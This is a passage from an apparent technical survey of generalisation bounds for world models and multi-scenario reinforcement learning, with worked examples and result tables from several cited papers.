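Homogeneity is easiest to justify when tasks share a robot and its physics and differ only in reward. *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples* argues that one set of dynamics parameters can then minimise the prediction error for every task. In this case, the distance between the tasks' dynamics is zero, but a new goal may still lead the robot to states that the data do not cover.

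### Representation errors as noise

Fang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unraveling and Improving Generalization in World Models*, examine representation error in more detail. They model a Dreamer-style latent state with a stochastic differential equation, which describes a quantity that changes through a predictable drift and random noise:

$$dz_t = (q + \varepsilon\sigma)\,dt + (\bar q + \varepsilon\bar\sigma)\,dB_t$$

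Here $q$ and $\bar q$ describe the encoder without error, $dB_t$ is the noise, and $\varepsilon$ sets the size of the error. If $\sigma = 0$, the error has no drift of its own. Fang and colleagues show that the expected loss is then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}(x^\varepsilon) = \mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}(x^0) + \varepsilon\mathcal{P} + \varepsilon^2\big(\mathcal{Q} + \tfrac12\mathcal{S}\big) + O(\varepsilon^3)$$

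where $x$ collects the model's internal variables. The term $\mathcal{S}$ depends on how sharply the loss curves, and for a convex loss it cannot be negative. Training with small errors can therefore favour flatter solutions, which Fang and colleagues associate with robustness. But $\mathcal{P}$ and $\mathcal{Q}$ can have either sign, so the formula does not guarantee a benefit. If $\sigma$ is not zero, further terms add a bias that can make training unstable.

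Their bound on how far an initial encoder error spreads through a rollout grows exponentially with the size of the model's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. They therefore add a penalty $\lambda\|J_\theta\|_F$ to the loss, which makes the model smoother. In MuJoCo tests with altered gravity, the rewards were:

| Gravity | Walker, ordinary | Walker, with penalty | Quadruped, ordinary | Quadruped, with penalty |
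|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 (training) | 967 | 967 | 968 | 972 |
| 6 | 750 | 906 | 875 | 753 |
| 4 | 663 | 755 | 519 | 543 |
| 2 | 381 | 679 | 329 | 401 |

The penalty helped in five of the six unseen cases. The theory does not predict this improvement because it concerns errors in the encoder. A change in gravity makes the learned dynamics wrong even with a perfect encoder. The theory also has no term for the number of training scenarios.

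Another test by Fang and colleagues shows that errors without drift help only when they are small. The team added strong noise without drift to the walker's encoder. After 600,000 steps, the ordinary model earned a reward of 43 and the penalised model earned 966.

### Counting scenarios by covering the range

Modi, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Side Information*, derive a bound that does count scenarios. Their agent sees the context before each episode, so it has nothing to infer. They assume that nearby contexts have similar dynamics and rewards:

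$$D_{\text{TV}}\big(p_c(\cdot|s,a),\, p_{c'}(\cdot|s,a)\big) \le \tfrac12 L_p\,\phi(c,c'), \qquad |r_c(s,a) - r_{c'}(s,a)| \le L_r\,\phi(c,c')$$

where $\phi$ is the distance between contexts. Their algorithm divides the range of contexts into $N$ small groups and learns one model per group. With high probability, the number of episodes in which its average reward per step is more than $\epsilon$ below the best possible is at most of order

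$$\frac{N H^2 |\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|}{\epsilon^3}\left(|\mathcal{S}| + \ln\frac{N|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|}{\delta}\,\ln\frac{N}{\delta}\right)$$

where $H$ is the episode length and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. If only the dynamics vary, each group may have a radius of at most $\epsilon/(8HL_p)$. Take $H = 50$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $L_p = 1$, so the radius is 0.00025. One hidden quantity that runs from 0 to 1 needs 2,000 groups. Two such quantities need 4 million, if $\phi$ is the larger of the two differences. Eight, the fewest that *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* uses for a robot, need about $2.6 \times 10^{26}$.

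No algorithm can avoid this growth if smoothness is the only assumption. Modi and colleagues construct problems in which data from one group give no information about the others, so the number of poor episodes must grow at least in proportion to $N$.

Under the stronger assumption that each scenario's transition probabilities are a known weighted average of those of $d$ unknown base scenarios, the bound grows only as a power of $d$. Even the cart does not fit this assumption, because an equal mixture of the 1- and 2-kilogram carts gains 0.10 or 0.05 at random, whereas every cart between them has a single fixed gain.

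### Distance and context error

Zhang, Sodhani and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Robust State Abstractions for Hidden-Parameter Block MDPs*, study scenarios that share a reward function but differ in dynamics. They give each training scenario a vector $\theta$ and train these vectors so that the distance between two of them matches the Wasserstein distance between the predicted next states. This gives the agent a learned estimate of how different two scenarios are. For a policy learned in scenario $i$ and used in scenario $j$, their transfer bound is

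$$\epsilon_R + \gamma\big(\epsilon_T + \epsilon_\theta + \|\theta_i - \theta_j\|_1\big)\frac{R_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)}$$

Here $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_T$ measure how much information about rewards and transitions the latent state loses, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the error in the estimated context. The bound also includes a distance term.

The printed bound, however, is too small. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 per step while standing and 0 after a fall, from which it cannot get up. It can also sit safely for a reward of 0.8 per step. In scenario $i$ it never falls, so the best policy is to stand. In scenario $j$ it falls with probability 0.01 at each standing step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the expected discounted return in scenario $j$ is 50.3 for standing and 80 for sitting, so the policy from scenario $i$ loses 29.7. The printed bound on this loss is less than 1. It lacks a factor of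 $1/(1-\gamma)$, which appears in a related theorem in the paper's appendix.

Zhang and colleagues also tested their method on families of eight Control Suite variants, such as cheetahs with different torsos. They trained on the second, third, sixth and seventh variants, then tested on the fourth and fifth, which lie inside the training range, and the first and eighth, which lie outside it. Performance was very similar on both pairs. If the variants are evenly spaced, the distance term predicts this result, because every test variant is one step from the nearest training variant.

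Zhang and colleagues present it as an advantage that their sample bound depends on the number of visits to each latent state and action, pooled over all scenarios, instead of the number of scenarios. However, this makes the sampling term the same for a million visits in one scenario as for one visit in each of a million scenarios, though only the second dataset covers a range of contexts. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026), which studies models that predict latent representations instead of observations, also gives a bound on planning error that depends on the number of samples.

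The distance between scenarios can also be expressed directly in terms of return. *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that any policy's returns in two tasks differ by at most $L$ times the distance $d$ between the tasks. Suppose a policy is within $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$ of the best return on the nearest training task. Moving to the test task can lower this policy's return by $Ld$ and raise the best policy's return by $Ld$, so its loss there is at most

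$$\varepsilon_{\text{train}} + 2Ld$$

A larger model can reduce only the first term, while new training tasks can reduce the second if they are closer to the test task. According to the paper, its smoothness assumption may fail when the structure of the tasks changes abruptly. *Learning Task Belief Similarity with Latent Dynamics for Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly uses a distance between latent task descriptions to bound how much a policy's value changes between tasks.

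### Adding the number of scenarios

Zhang and colleagues contrast their approach with multitask representation learning, in which tasks share learned features. They describe a result by D'Eramo and colleagues that extends single-task value bounds to several tasks by averaging the loss across them. This average is taken over the training tasks, and extending it to a new task requires further assumptions.

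Liu (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, makes the step to new tasks explicit. The agent learns shared parameters $\theta$ from $n$ scenarios $\mathcal{M}_1, \dots, \mathcal{M}_n$ and then produces a policy with parameters $\phi_i$ for each one. MrCoM's combination of a shared world model and a separate policy per scenario has this form. For rewards between 0 and 1, the average training return exceeds the expected test return by at most

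$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left[\sqrt{2D(P\|Q)} + \sqrt{\frac{2I(\theta;\mathcal{M}_{1:n})}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{2\sum_i I(\phi_i;\mathcal{M}_i|\theta)}{n}}\right]$$

$D(P\|Q)$ is the KL divergence from the test distribution $Q$ to the training distribution $P$. The mutual information $I(\theta;\mathcal{M}_{1:n})$ measures, in nats, how much information the shared parameters contain about the particular training scenarios. The last term likewise measures how much information each policy contains about its own scenario.

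For an example with $\gamma = 0.99$, let $D$ be 0.005, let the shared parameters contain 1 nat about the training scenarios, and let each policy contain 0.005 nats about its own:

| Training scenarios | Distance term | Shared-parameter term | Policy term | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 44.7 | 10 | 64.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 14.1 | 10 | 34.1 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1.4 | 10 | 21.4 |

More scenarios reduce only the middle term, and only if the shared parameters do not memorise them. One nat is very little information for a neural network to store. If the network stores half a nat about every scenario, the middle term stays at 100, the largest possible return, however many scenarios there are.

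Another weakness of the distance term is that it is infinite if some training scenarios cannot occur in the test. In Lee and colleagues' moderate and extreme tests, every test value lies outside the training range, so the bound provides no guarantee. Liu's separate analysis of narrower test sets avoids the infinite term. It suggests that adding scenarios only weakly related to the target may bring little benefit and can even loosen the bound.

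### A bound on the world model itself

Liu's result concerns policy returns. In *Context and Diversity Matter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) bound the prediction error of a world model given $T$ steps of experience from an unseen environment $e_0$. They distinguish two ways to use this context.

In environment recognition, the model identifies which of its training environments $\mathcal{E}$ it appears to be in. Its error is at most

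$$\min\!\left[\frac{k(|\mathcal{E}|-1)}{\sqrt T},\; \max_{e_1,e_2\in\mathcal{E}} D_{\text{TV}}(p_{e_1},p_{e_2})\right] + \min_{e\in\mathcal{E}} D_{\text{TV}}(\hat p_e, p_{e_0})$$

where $k$ is a constant. The first part is the cost of choosing the wrong environment. It can grow with the number of environments, because there are more to tell apart, but shrinks with a longer context. The last part is the error of the best match, which combines fit and distance. A longer context does not reduce it, but a closer training environment can.

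In environment learning, the model infers the new dynamics from the context. Its error bound has no best-match term and falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$, but it grows with the number of states and actions. With 100 fully observed states, two actions and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem applies only to contexts of at least 1.5 million steps, and at 1.5 million the bound is still 0.48.

Trained models need far less context than that. Wang and colleagues trained world models on either 128 or 32,000 simulated mazes, with 320 million video frames in both cases. L2World is their own model, built for long contexts. The table gives the quality of next-frame predictions in decibels, where higher is better:

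| Model | Training mazes | Seen mazes, 1 step of context | Seen, 10,000 steps | Unseen mazes, 1 step | Unseen, 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2World | 128 | 18.5 | 26.0 | 17.5 | 21.5 |
| L2World | 32,000 | 16.8 | 25.1 | 16.4 | 24.7 |
| DreamerV3 | 128 | 17.1 | 22.4 | 14.3 | 13.5 |
| DreamerV3 | 32,000 | 16.4 | 21.9 | 16.8 | 22.1 |

When trained on 32,000 mazes, L2World and DreamerV3 both predicted unseen mazes almost as well as seen ones. After 10,000 steps of context, L2World trained on 128 mazes was about 1 decibel better on seen mazes than L2World trained on 32,000, but about 3 decibels worse on unseen ones. DreamerV3 trained on 128 mazes did not benefit from the context in unseen mazes. The training sets contained the same amount of data, so the difference comes from how many mazes they covered.

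Wang and colleagues also varied gravity, masses and pole length in CartPole. A model trained on four environments predicted those four well but did much worse on unseen ones. An earlier checkpoint from the same run was worse on the four but better on the unseen ones, which suggests that longer training made the model rely more on memorised environments. Training on 8,000 environments from a wide range gave the best results on unseen ones, although this model needed more than ten steps of context to overtake the one trained on four. A model trained on 8,000 environments from a narrow range did only about as well as one trained on 16 from the wide range.
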